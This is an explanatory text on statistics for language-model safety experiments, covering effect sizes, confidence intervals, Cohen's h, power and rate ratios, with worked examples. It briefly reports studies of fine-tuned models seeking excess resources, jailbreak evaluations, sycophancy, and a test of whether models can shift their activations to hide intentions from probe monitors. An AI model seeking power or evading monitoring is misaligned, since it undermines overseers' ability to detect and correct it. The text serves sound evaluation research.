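# Effect sizes, bootstrap intervals and random seeds in language-model safety experiments

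## What a comparison between two conditions estimates

Experiments on language-model safety usually compare how often a model misbehaves under two or more conditions, such as with and without a warning in the prompt, or before and after further training. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get a harmless answer on one run and a harmful answer on another. Two measured frequencies will therefore rarely match, even when the change between conditions had no effect. An effect size measures how large the difference is. A confidence interval, which researchers often compute with a resampling method called the bootstrap, gives a range for how far chance could have moved the measured difference. Random seeds are numbers that fix a program's random choices, and rerunning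 an experiment with new seeds is a direct way to see how much the result depends on those choices.

In most of these experiments, a condition is one version of the set-up, and a scenario is one test case, such as a prompt, a task or a simulated situation. A response is one output of the model on a scenario. A judge, now usually a second language model, labels each response as harmful or not. The condition's rate is the share of its responses that the judge labels harmful.

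Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Kaplan trained one copy on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions and another on subtly harmful answers to the same questions. Both copies then answered 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether they would take more resources or influence than a task needed. The copy trained on correct answers declined to do so in 96.6% of its replies, and the copy trained on harmful answers declined in 84.5%, a gap of 12 percentage points with a 95% interval from 8 to 17.

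The difference is 12 points, and the interval measures how precisely the experiment estimated it. Neither measures how far the result extends. Kaplan had let the model reason step by step before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same two copies differed by 43 points, far outside the interval. The interval was still correct, because it covered only the chance variation from drawing those questions and replies, and the reasoning setting was fixed in the original experiment.

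Size, precision and reach are easily confused because any statement of precision refers to some population, which authors often don't name. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of evaluations partly to make evaluators choose a population. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions. The same data can therefore show that two models differ on the fixed questions without showing that they differ across the population.

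### An invented experiment

Suppose a model answers each of 100 scenarios 10 times under a baseline prompt and 10 times under a prompt that adds a warning. The judge labels 300 of 1,000 responses harmful in the baseline condition and 180 of 1,000 in the warning condition.

| Condition | Harmful responses | Rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 of 1,000 | 30.0% | 1.45 points | 27.2 to 32.8% |
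| Warning | 180 of 1,000 | 18.0% | 1.21 points | 15.6 to 20.4% |

The rate difference is 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points. This is the simplest effect size for two rates. Others include Cohen's h, which compares the rates after a transformation.

The remaining columns depend on the standard error, the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the experiment many times. For a rate p from n independent responses it is

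SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

and for the difference between two independent rates the variances (the squared standard errors) add:

SE = √( 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000 ) = 0.0189, or 1.89 points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With samples of this size and rates well away from 0 and 100%, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a good approximation. The intervals in the table use this formula, which gives a range of 8.3 to 15.7 points for the difference.

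A test statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, here z = 12 / 1.89 = 6.35. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. For z = 6.35 it is about 2 in 10 billion. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below -1.96.

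Neither z nor the p-value is an effect size, since both depend on the amount of data as well as on the difference. With 100,000 independent responses per condition, a fall from 30% to 28.7% would produce about the same z as the 12-point fall does here. Kaplan gives the example of a study reporting that a model's misalignment rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each rate came from 1,000 independent responses, the study found 4 bad responses and then 9, z is 1.39, and chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 responses each, z is 4.40. A reader who has only the percentages cannot tell which sample size the study used.

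All of this arithmetic assumes that the responses are independent, meaning that once a condition's overall rate is known, learning the label of one response would not change the odds on the label of another. There is good reason to doubt this in the invented experiment, because each scenario has ten responses and some scenarios are far more likely than others to elicit misbehavior. This grouping is called clustering, and a later section tests how it affects the 1.89 points. Until then, 1.89, 6.35 and the two intervals in the table are the naive analysis, which is correct if the 2,000 responses are independent.

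### What could have come out differently

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the experiment were repeated, so its meaning depends on what would change between repetitions. Someone who ran the invented experiment again could draw new scenarios, sample new responses, use another judge or reword the two prompts. In experiments that train a model, the training run could also differ.

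Safety tests often have few scenarios. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers evaluate jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its safety rules) and finds problems at every stage, from the choice of prompts through the attack software to the judge. The common collections hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval doesn't account for differences between test prompts and what real users type.

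Beyer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a 2024 claim by OpenAI researchers that o1 refused more harmful requests than its rivals and fewer harmless ones. They read the results on the public test sets off a chart. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247. On 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, the counts were 232 and 222. The formula above gives z = 2.91 for the harmful prompts and 1.55 for the harmless ones, so the public data support only the part of the claim about harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues add that the whole claim is sound, because OpenAI also had larger internal test sets.

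Variation from sampling responses is the easiest to measure, because experimenters can run the same condition twice. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models, and the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions. Some experimenters avoid this noise by having the model always choose its most probable token, which makes the output repeatable. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots do sample, and that a model that looks safe under the repeatable setting may still produce harmful text in a fair share of real conversations.

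How much the judge matters is not settled. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 prompt-and-response pairs from the safety benchmark AILuminate under several prompt wordings, then split up the variance of the average score. Differences between judges, including their disagreements over particular items and differences in how the wording affected them, accounted for 73% of that variance. Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16% of the noise in a comparison to the judge. The two figures are not directly comparable because Kaplan scored the same replies twice with one judge, which tests whether the judge is consistent with itself, while Messing asked what would happen with a different judge. Messing also studied the level of a single score, and a judge that is too strict in both conditions distorts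 the difference between them much less than it distorts each score.

A judge that makes errors at the same rates in both conditions shrinks the measured difference but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both conditions. A true difference of 12 points then shows up as (0.90 − 0.05) × 12 = 10.2 points. The problem is more serious when the judge's error rates depend on the condition, which Beyer and colleagues found does happen. They compared two popular judges on more than five million responses, and the gap between the judges' verdicts shifted by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% from one model to another. If the warning in the invented experiment led the model to phrase its harmful answers more cautiously, and the judge missed some of them for that reason, part of the 12-point difference would come from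 the judge's errors. Collecting more responses would not fix this, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

Prompt wording can matter very little or a great deal. On AILuminate, Messing found that wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it was no longer the same test. Many answers to it ran on until the software cut them off, and scoring those as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The software around the model can also change results. When Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one model under several defensible settings, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47%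 without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The invented experiment has only one baseline wording and one warning wording, so its 12-point difference strictly applies only to that pair.

The training run adds variation only when a condition involves training, and checking that variation takes a lot of compute. Kaplan repeated the fully harmful training with a new seed and got a drop of 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 in the first run. That is reassuring, but two runs are weak evidence of how much a third would vary. The invented experiment uses one finished model, and its data are not evidence about any other model.

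Messing adds up the sources of error he could vary and concludes that naive standard errors in his safety and ideology applications were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected ones are roughly two to three times as large. The correction allows for new judges and new wordings, which he says makes it too cautious for a researcher who only wants to know about a fixed panel of judges. It also doesn't carry over directly to a difference between two conditions, because error that the conditions share partly cancels.

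### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Reviews of published work suggest that most evaluations don't address these questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites this figure, rightly cautions that differences reported in the other articles are not necessarily noise, but that readers cannot check whether they are. Beyer and colleagues call statements of uncertainty rare in jailbreak research, though they give no percentage.

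Cost is one reason some studies report no intervals. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), several influential benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, give single figures without formal intervals or statistical tests, and agent benchmarks are often expensive to run because each task can take a long series of paid model calls. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and they accept that a small sample is enough when the effect is large. In the invented experiment, a 12-point difference would still have a z of 2.46 with 150 independent responses per condition. With 50, z would be 1.42, too low to distinguish the warning's effect from chance.

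Lack of a method is a weak reason to omit error bars. The formulas are decades old, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply them to language-model evaluations. Error bars are needed even when a test is large. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models, each tested on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. The reanalysis used only overall scores because question-by-question results were not public. A test on those results would probably have separated more of the pairs.

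Some published intervals cover less uncertainty than a reader would assume. Messing lists benchmarks whose intervals reflect only variation across repeated runs on the same items, not the choice of items. In its system cards, the documents it issues with new models, OpenAI also resamples only the attempts at each problem, and warns that this method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

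## Cohen's h: definition, derivation and behaviour

The standard error of a rate depends on the rate itself, through the product p(1 − p). This product is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at either end, so a difference of a given size is harder to detect in the middle of the scale than near the ends. With 46 independent responses per condition, a test at the 5% level has a 48% chance of detecting a 20-point fall from 65% to 45%, and an 82% chance of detecting a 20-point fall from 25% to 5%.

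The psychologist Jacob Cohen wanted a scale on which equal distances are equally easy to detect. He was writing a handbook on planning the size of studies, and such a scale let him print one required sample size for each distance instead of one for every pair of rates. The scale replaces each rate p with

φ = 2 arcsin(√p),

and Cohen's h is the difference between the two transformed rates:

h = φ₁ − φ₂ = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

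The arcsine is in radians, so φ rises from 0 at a rate of 0% to π (about 3.14) at 100%. h therefore lies between −π and π. A positive h means the first condition has the higher rate. Researchers who care only about the size of the difference drop the sign.

In the invented experiment, 30% becomes 1.159 and 18% becomes 0.876, so h = 0.283. The same gap gives a larger h when the percentages are closer to 0% or 100%. Kaplan's two medical models declined extra resources in 96.6% and 84.5% of their replies, also a 12-point gap, but h is 0.44.

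Geometrically, φ is an angle in a half circle whose diameter is a line running from 0% to 100%. Each rate on the line has a point directly above it on the arc, and φ is the angle at the centre between the 0% end and that point. The angle at the centre between the points for the two conditions is h. The arc is steep near the ends, so a short step along the line there covers a long stretch of arc.

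### Why the transformation evens out the variance

The derivation uses an approximation called the delta method. If an estimate is off by a small amount, a smooth function of the estimate is off by roughly that amount times the function's slope. The function's variance is therefore roughly the estimate's variance times the slope squared. The slope of φ at a rate p is

dφ/dp = 1 / √( p(1 − p) ),

and the variance of a rate from n independent responses is p(1 − p)/n, so

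Var(φ) ≈ [ 1 / (p(1 − p)) ] × [ p(1 − p) / n ] = 1/n.

The rate cancels, so the variance depends only on the number of responses. *The arcsine is asinine* (Warton and Hui, 2011), an ecology paper that argues against the transformation, gives the variance as 1/(4n) because it leaves out the factor of 2 in front of the arcsine.

It follows from the slope that when two rates are close together, h is roughly their difference divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is halfway between them. This divisor is the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no response. For the invented experiment it is 0.427, which gives 0.12 / 0.427 = 0.281, close to the exact value of 0.283. For rates between 20% and 80%, the divisor is between 0.4 and 0.5, so h is 2 to 2.5 times the rate difference written as a fraction. For rates near 1%, the divisor is about 0.1, so h is about ten times the difference.

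Since the variances of two independent estimates add, the standard error of h is

SE(h) = √( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ ),

and the 95% interval is h ± 1.96 SE(h). With 1,000 responses per condition the standard error is 0.0447 and the interval runs from 0.195 to 0.371. Few readers have a feel for those numbers, but they are easy to turn back into rates. If the baseline rate is exactly 30%, the two ends of the interval correspond to warning rates of 21.5% and 14.8%.

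For equal groups the test statistic simplifies to

z = h √(n/2),

which here is 6.33. The naive analysis of the rate difference gave 6.35. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, a short guide to his handbook, notes that a test on h gives effectively the same result as the chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both conditions had the same rate. In the invented experiment the chi-square statistic is 39.5, and the square of z from h is 40.0.

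When the groups differ in size, the smaller one limits how precisely h can be estimated. If the baseline condition has 100 responses, the standard error of h can't fall below √(1/100) = 0.10, however many responses the other condition has. If an experimenter instead compares one measured rate with a fixed number, such as a limit of 1% in a company's safety policy, only the measured rate has sampling error, and the standard error is √(1/n).

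### How many responses a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test reaches significance when a difference of a stated size really exists. Across repetitions of an experiment, z varies around h√(n/2) with a standard deviation of about 1. To exceed 1.96 in 80% of repetitions, z must be centred 0.84 above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting h√(n/2) = 1.96 + 0.84 and solving for n gives

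n ≈ 15.7 / h² per condition.

This comes to 393 responses per condition for h = 0.2, 63 for h = 0.5 and 25 for h = 0.8. The unrounded value for the first is 392.4, which Cohen prints as 392. He proposed 80% power as a convention, which makes missing a real effect four times as likely as a false alarm (20% against 5%). He thought much higher power would usually need more data than investigators had the resources to collect.

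The formula gives about 196 responses per condition for the invented experiment's h of 0.283. Rare behaviour requires far more responses. Kaplan's example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% has an h of only 0.063, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,900 responses per condition.

Solving the formula for h shows that the smallest effect an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is 3.96/√n, where n is the number of responses per condition. With 100 responses per condition, this is 0.40, such as a fall from 30% to 14%. With 40 responses, one for each prompt in the smaller jailbreak studies, the rate would have to fall from 30% to 7%.

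All these figures assume independent responses, and clustering usually raises the number required.

Sometimes an experimenter wants to show that a change to a model did not make it more harmful. A non-significant result is weak evidence for that unless the test had high power. Cohen cites a review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer of articles in one volume of a psychology journal. In seven studies, the researchers took a non-significant result as confirming that there was no effect. The median power of those studies to detect a medium-sized effect was 25%.

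The remedy in Cohen's handbook is to decide in advance which h would be negligible, then collect enough responses to detect it with high power. For 95% power, the test needs about 26/h² responses per condition. If the baseline rate of harm is 0.1% and the experimenter considers an h of 0.05 negligible (here, a rise to 0.32%), that is about 10,400 per condition, far more than the number of prompts in the common jailbreak collections.

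### Small, medium and large

Cohen called an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the primer, he explains that a medium effect should be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer, a small effect noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect as far above medium as small is below it. He says the definitions "were made subjectively", though surveys later found that medium was close to the average effect in various fields.

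Cohen was more cautious about the labels "small", "medium" and "large" than most people who use them. In his handbook, he warned that they are relative to a field and even to a research method, and he recommended them only when there is no better basis for a judgement. For differences between rates, he advised readers to avoid them if possible and to use values from theory or from experience in their own area. He had behavioural science in mind, and his reasoning did not concern the harm that a response might do.

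The labels also put very different changes together:

| Change in rate | Rate difference | h | Place on Cohen's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 1 point | 0.20 | small |
| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 0.20 | small |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.04 | far below small |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 points | 0.14 | below small |
| 1% to 10% | 9 points | 0.44 | just below medium |
| 18% to 30% | 12 points | 0.28 | a little above small |
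| 0% to 15.2% | 15.2 points | 0.80 | large |
| 30% to 69% | 39 points | 0.80 | large |

Three of these changes are tenfold rises, and their h values run from 0.04 to 0.44. For low rates h is close to 2(√p₁ − √p₂), so a tenfold rise from a starting rate p gives an h of about 4.3√p. The same proportional rise therefore gives a smaller h when the behaviour is rarer.

This is a serious problem when a harm is rare and severe. Suppose a model gives usable help with a violent crime in 0.1% of risky conversations, and an update raises the rate to 1%. Over a million such conversations, the number of harmful answers goes from 1,000 to 10,000. Yet h for this change is only 0.14, which is below the value that Cohen called small. For a model that never gave such help before the update, the rate would have to reach 6.1% to count as a medium effect and 15.2% to count as a large one.

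Measured by h, a rise from 0% to 1% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, so h gives rare events more weight than the plain rate difference does. Cohen meant the label "small" to exclude trivial effects, but many readers will take it to mean negligible. h also doesn't measure how bad each harmful response is or how many people use the model. For a severe harm, it makes more sense to set a limit on the rate itself, such as one response in 1,000, and check whether the interval for the rate stays below it. The experimenter can still use h to plan the sample size and leave out the label.

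### Rates near 0 or 100%, and small samples

The variance of φ is only approximately 1/n, and the approximation fails when a condition has very few responses of one kind. For a rare behaviour, its accuracy depends on the expected number of harmful responses, which is n times the rate, so it can fail even when n is large. The true variance is about 1.14/n when the expected number is 5, about 1.6/n when it is 1 or 2, and only 0.36/n when it is 0.1.

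The test on h can give too many false positives when harmful responses are rare. Suppose one condition produces no harmful responses in 1,000 and the other produces two. The formulas above give h = 0.089 and z = 2.00, which is significant at the 5% level. But if both conditions had the same true rate, two harmful responses would both fall in the same condition about half the time. Collecting more harmless responses doesn't help, because with x harmful responses against none, z is close to √(2x) whatever n is. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000 in both conditions, the test finds a significant difference in about 19% of experiments of this size, instead of the intended 5%.

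Cohen's handbook reprints a correction for this case, which replaces an observed rate of zero with 1/(4n), and a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(4n), before the transformation. In the example, this lowers z to 1.29, a much more sensible value.

When neither condition produces a harmful response, h is zero, and with 1,000 responses each the interval is ±0.088. If the true rate in one condition is zero, the upper end corresponds to a rate of 0.19% in the other. That is too low, since an exact 95% interval for a single condition with no harmful responses in 1,000 extends to 0.37%.

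A common rule is to trust the approximation only if each condition has at least five harmful and five harmless responses. Otherwise, Fisher's exact test is safer. It holds the total number of harmful responses fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them between the conditions at least as unevenly as in the data. If each condition has 1,000 responses and one has no harmful ones, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under this test.

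### The case against the arcsine transformation

Ecologists used the arcsine transformation for decades. In a sample of *Ecology* articles from 2008 and 2009, Warton and Hui found 51 that analysed proportions. Twenty of them used the transformation, and 13 used logistic regression, which Warton and Hui recommend. Logistic regression models the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and works from the counts, so analysts don't need to even out the variance first.

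Their first complaint is that the results are hard to interpret. A logistic regression coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change, but a change on the arcsine scale has no simple meaning. Their second complaint is about predictions. In one data set, leaves that took longer to expand lost a larger share of their area. Yet a straight line fitted to the transformed data predicted the same loss, 0.42%, for leaves that took 5.35 days and leaves that took 19. This happened because the line fell below zero at short expansion times, and converting back to percentages made those negative values positive.

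Warton and Hui also object that the transformation evens out the variance only if every proportion comes from the same number of trials, and that it does so poorly near 0 and 100%. Finally, they compared the power of the methods by simulating two groups of proportions, each proportion out of 12 trials. Logistic methods detected real differences more often in every case but, as they point out, much of that advantage in small samples arose because the logistic tests also gave more false alarms. After a correction for this, logistic regression that allowed for extra variation between observations still had more power in small samples, usually by 5 to 15%.

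Most of these objections concern fitting models on the arcsine scale, and they matter less when h only summarises two rates. Calculating h doesn't involve extrapolating a line, so the impossible predictions don't arise. Unequal group sizes aren't a problem because the standard error formula includes n₁ and n₂ separately. With two large groups of independent responses, the test on h and the chi-square test agree closely, as they did in the invented experiment.

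Cohen's h is still hard to interpret on its own. An h of 0.283 means little to most readers until they see that the two rates are 30% and 18%, and many other pairs of rates give the same value. Anyone who reports h should therefore report both rates with it.

Two of Warton and Hui's warnings apply fully to h. The first concerns proportions that are not counts of yes-or-no outcomes. If a judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 10 and the experimenter divides the average by 10, the result looks like a rate, but its variance is not p(1 − p)/n, so the formula for the standard error of h is wrong. The second concerns data that vary more than independent trials would, as clustered responses do. The standard error of h ignores this extra variation, as does ordinary logistic regression, which gave too many false positives in Warton and Hui's simulations even with larger samples.

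Some statisticians defend the transformation for testing as well. *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design* (Laurencelle and Cousineau, 2023) extends it to experiments with several groups, several factors or repeated measurements. The paper's framework, ANOPA, works like analysis of variance, the standard method for comparing several means. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a page in the ANOPA software documentation, answers Warton and Hui by arguing that logistic regression has badly inflated false-alarm rates because the logit (the logarithm of the odds) does not stabilise the variance.

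That reply is not convincing. Logistic regression uses the correct variance for each rate, so it doesn't matter that the logit doesn't even out the variance. When the data had no extra variation, Warton and Hui found that false alarms were a practical problem only in extreme cases, such as three proportions per group and a true rate of 5%. The documentation page also wrongly describes their smallest design as three participants per group, when it had three proportions per group, each out of 12.

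The page's example is more useful as a warning about small samples. It compares one group with three successes out of three and another with none out of three. ANOPA, which uses a corrected form of the transformation and a further adjustment for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.023. The page supports this with a count of outcomes. If success and failure are equally likely, only 2 of the 64 possible results are this extreme, a probability of 0.031. Fisher's test gives 0.10 for the same data. The uncorrected formula for h gives a z of 3.85 and a p-value of about 0.0001, which is far too small compared with either exact calculation.

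### A published example

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) report h with its formula and a 95% interval in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They wanted to know whether language models can deliberately change their own activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. A model with that ability might be able to hide unsafe intentions from monitoring software that reads activations.

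In each session a model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as positive or negative sentiment from the model's activations. The score rewarded activations that the probe classed as positive in one condition and negative in another. The experimenters also asked the model whether the sentence was positive or negative. They used h to compare how often it answered "positive" after the last turn in the two conditions. The experiment covered four open models, three data sets and five depths within each model.

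Each condition had 256 sentences, or 245 in one data set, so the standard error of h is about 0.09 and the interval extends about 0.17 on either side. The interval therefore includes zero for any h below 0.17. However, the formula assumes independent samples, and both conditions used the same sentences. To test significance, Aoki and colleagues used McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing by using only the sentences whose answer differed between the conditions.

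The interval for h and the McNemar test can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the two conditions produced different answers for nine of the 256 sentences, all in the expected direction, raising the share of positive answers from 50% to 53.5%. Then h is 0.07 with an interval from −0.10 to 0.24, while the one-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002. Here the interval is too wide because it doesn't account for how closely the answers to each sentence match across conditions.

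After correction for multiple testing, 45 of the 120 tests on the models' answers and the probe's readings were significant. Aoki and colleagues describe all the effects as small because every h, and every Cohen's d (a difference between means divided by a standard deviation), was below 0.5. This uses the label loosely, since 0.5 is Cohen's value for a medium effect. In a follow-up experiment, where the prompt revealed that the score came from the model's activations, the largest h was 0.49. That is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 73.5%, which few people would call small. The paper's doubts about deliberate control are better supported by two other findings. The effects were inconsistent across models and data sets, and the activations themselves shifted by at most a quarter of a standard deviation in the follow-up.

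## Choosing between differences, ratios and standardized effect sizes

Cohen's h is useful for planning a study, but it is a poor guide to how many harmful responses a change prevents. The rate difference is a better guide. It uses the untransformed rates, as do three other effect sizes for yes-or-no outcomes.

The rate ratio, which medical researchers call the relative risk, is one rate divided by the other. The odds ratio is one odds divided by the other. For a rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of harmful responses for each harmless one. The number of cases per harm avoided is 1 divided by the rate difference (as a fraction, not a percentage). Doctors call it the number needed to treat, or the number needed to harm when a change makes things worse.

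For the invented experiment, the values are:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | 30% − 18% | 12 points | 8.3 to 15.7 |
| Rate ratio | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Odds ratio | (180/820) / (300/700) | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Number per harm avoided | 1 / 0.12 | 8.3 | 6.4 to 12.1 |
| Cohen's h | 1.159 − 0.876 | 0.283 | 0.195 to 0.371 |

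The intervals for the two ratios come from their logarithms, because the sampling distribution of a ratio is lopsided and its logarithm is closer to normal. The standard errors are

SE(ln rate ratio) = √( (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ) = 0.083,

SE(ln odds ratio) = √( 1/300 + 1/700 + 1/180 + 1/820 ) = 0.107.

The warning prevents 12 harmful responses in every 100 conversations, or 40% of those that would otherwise occur, so it has to appear in about eight conversations to prevent one. The odds ratio can't be restated this simply, and people often mistake it for a rate ratio. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised medical trials, reprints results from an exercise trial with very similar rates. At six weeks, 46 of 150 patients (31%) under usual care had moderate to severe pain, against 28 of 153 (18%) in the exercise group. The adjusted odds ratio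 was 1.90. A reader who took that for a rate ratio would think pain was 90% more common under usual care, when it was 68% more common.

A rate ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Of Kaplan's two medical models, the copy trained on harmful answers declined extra resources in 84.5% of its replies, and the other did so in 96.6%. That copy declined 0.87 times as often as the other, which sounds minor, but it failed to decline 4.6 times as often. The rates differ by 12.1 percentage points for either outcome, and the odds ratio is 0.19 for declining and its reciprocal, 5.2, for failing to decline.

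### A common harm and a rare one

Suppose the harm in the invented experiment is insulting replies, and the company that runs the model can afford the warning or a filter, but not both. Among risky requests, the filter lowers the share of replies that give usable help with a violent crime from 3% to 0.1%.

| Measure | Warning (30% to 18%) | Filter (3% to 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | 12 points | 2.9 points |
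| Rate ratio | 0.60 | 0.033 |
| Odds ratio | 0.51 | 0.032 |
| Number per harm avoided | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| Cohen's h | 0.283 | 0.285 |

The warning's rate difference is four times the filter's. The filter has a much better rate ratio, because it removes 97% of its target harm and the warning removes 40%. Their values of Cohen's h are nearly equal.

To prevent as much harm as possible, a company needs to multiply the rate difference by the number of conversations and by the damage each harmful response does. With 100,000 conversations of each kind, the warning prevents 12,000 insults and the filter prevents 2,900 answers that help with a violent crime. The filter is the better choice if one such answer does more than 4.1 times as much damage as an insult, and few people would dispute that it does.

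The number per harm avoided gives the same information in a form that makes costs easy to calculate. If the filter adds a tenth of a cent to each conversation, preventing one harmful answer costs about three and a half cents. Some medical journals require this number for every randomised trial with a yes-or-no outcome, according to *The performance of different propensity-score methods for estimating differences in proportions*.

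The rate ratio is more useful for predicting what will happen where the baseline rate is different. If users of another product get insulting replies only 2% of the time, the warning can't lower that rate by 12 points, but it might still prevent 40% of those replies. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends relative measures because, in medicine, they are generally more stable across levels of baseline risk. We can't assume the same of prompts. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, software that manages a model's calls and combines their outputs. One scaffold split each task into parts for separate calls to the model. On the same questions about sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), it lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and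 raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4, so no single difference or ratio could have predicted both results.

Ratios on their own can also make a small change look impressive. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* describes evidence that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug when its effect is presented as a 50% cut in the risk of death than when the same effect is presented as a cut from 2% to 1%, or as one life saved per 100 patients treated.

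h is the right choice for power planning. The formula 15.7/h² gives slightly under 200 responses per condition to detect either change with 80% power. That figure is too optimistic for the filter, because at a rate of 0.1%, 200 responses would contain only 0.2 harmful ones on average, far too few for the approximation behind h to hold.

### Why regressions use the odds ratio

The odds ratio is popular because of logistic regression, which estimates the effect of a condition while adjusting for other variables, such as the model or the type of scenario. Logistic regression multiplies the odds, so its predicted rates always stay between 0 and 100%. A regression that adds a fixed number of points to every rate can predict rates below zero, and one that doubles every rate turns 60% into 120%.

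A drawback of the odds ratio is that it is non-collapsible, meaning that its overall value can differ from its value in every subgroup even when the groups being compared are balanced. Suppose half the scenarios are provocative and half are mild, and an intervention lowers the harmful rate from 90% to 50% in the provocative half and from 50% to 10% in the mild half. The odds ratio is 1/9, or 0.11, in each half. Over all scenarios, the rate falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds ratio is 0.18. Both odds ratios are correct. The rate difference is 40 points both in each half and overall.

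Adjusting for a variable therefore changes what an odds ratio means, as *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* explains. The unadjusted odds ratio describes the whole mixture of scenarios, while the adjusted one compares results among scenarios that share the same value of that variable. Gringras's regression has a term for each model and each benchmark, so its odds ratios are adjusted. The study's main results are rate differences, which are easier to use. Over all models and benchmarks, the task-splitting scaffold lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one additional unsafe response in every 14. Gringras ties the figure of 14 to the study's particular mix of benchmarks. Including more sycophancy questions or testing other models would change it.

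### Zero rates and averages of ratios

If the baseline condition has no harmful responses, the rate ratio and odds ratio require division by zero. If only the other condition has none, both ratios are zero and the usual intervals can't be calculated because they use the logarithm of the ratio. Analysts often add half a response to every count. With 0 harmful responses in 1,000 at baseline and 3 in 1,000 after an update, this gives a rate ratio of 3.5/0.5 = 7, while adding a tenth of a response gives 31. The ratio depends too heavily on an arbitrary constant to be worth reporting, and the two counts are enough. The rate difference is 0.3 percentage points with either constant or with none, although its simple standard error is too small here because the formula treats the baseline rate of zero as certain.

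If an experimenter calculates a ratio for each scenario and averages the results, scenarios with no harmful responses at baseline drop out, because their ratios would require dividing by zero. With ten responses per scenario, there will be many of these, and they are often the scenarios where an intervention had the most room to increase the rate of harmful responses.

Even without zeros, the average of the ratios can contradict the ratio of the averages. Suppose a warning raises the harmful rate from 10% to 20% in one scenario and lowers it from 80% to 40% in another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 would suggest that the warning increases harm by 25%. But the average rate falls from 45% to 30%, a ratio of 0.67. Dividing baseline by warning instead gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each condition appears 25% worse than the other. Averaging the logarithms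 removes this contradiction and gives a typical ratio of 1, but it still gives a rise from 10% to 20% as much weight as a fall from 80% to 40%. Rate differences avoid these problems when every scenario has the same number of responses, because their average, −15 points, equals the difference between the average rates.

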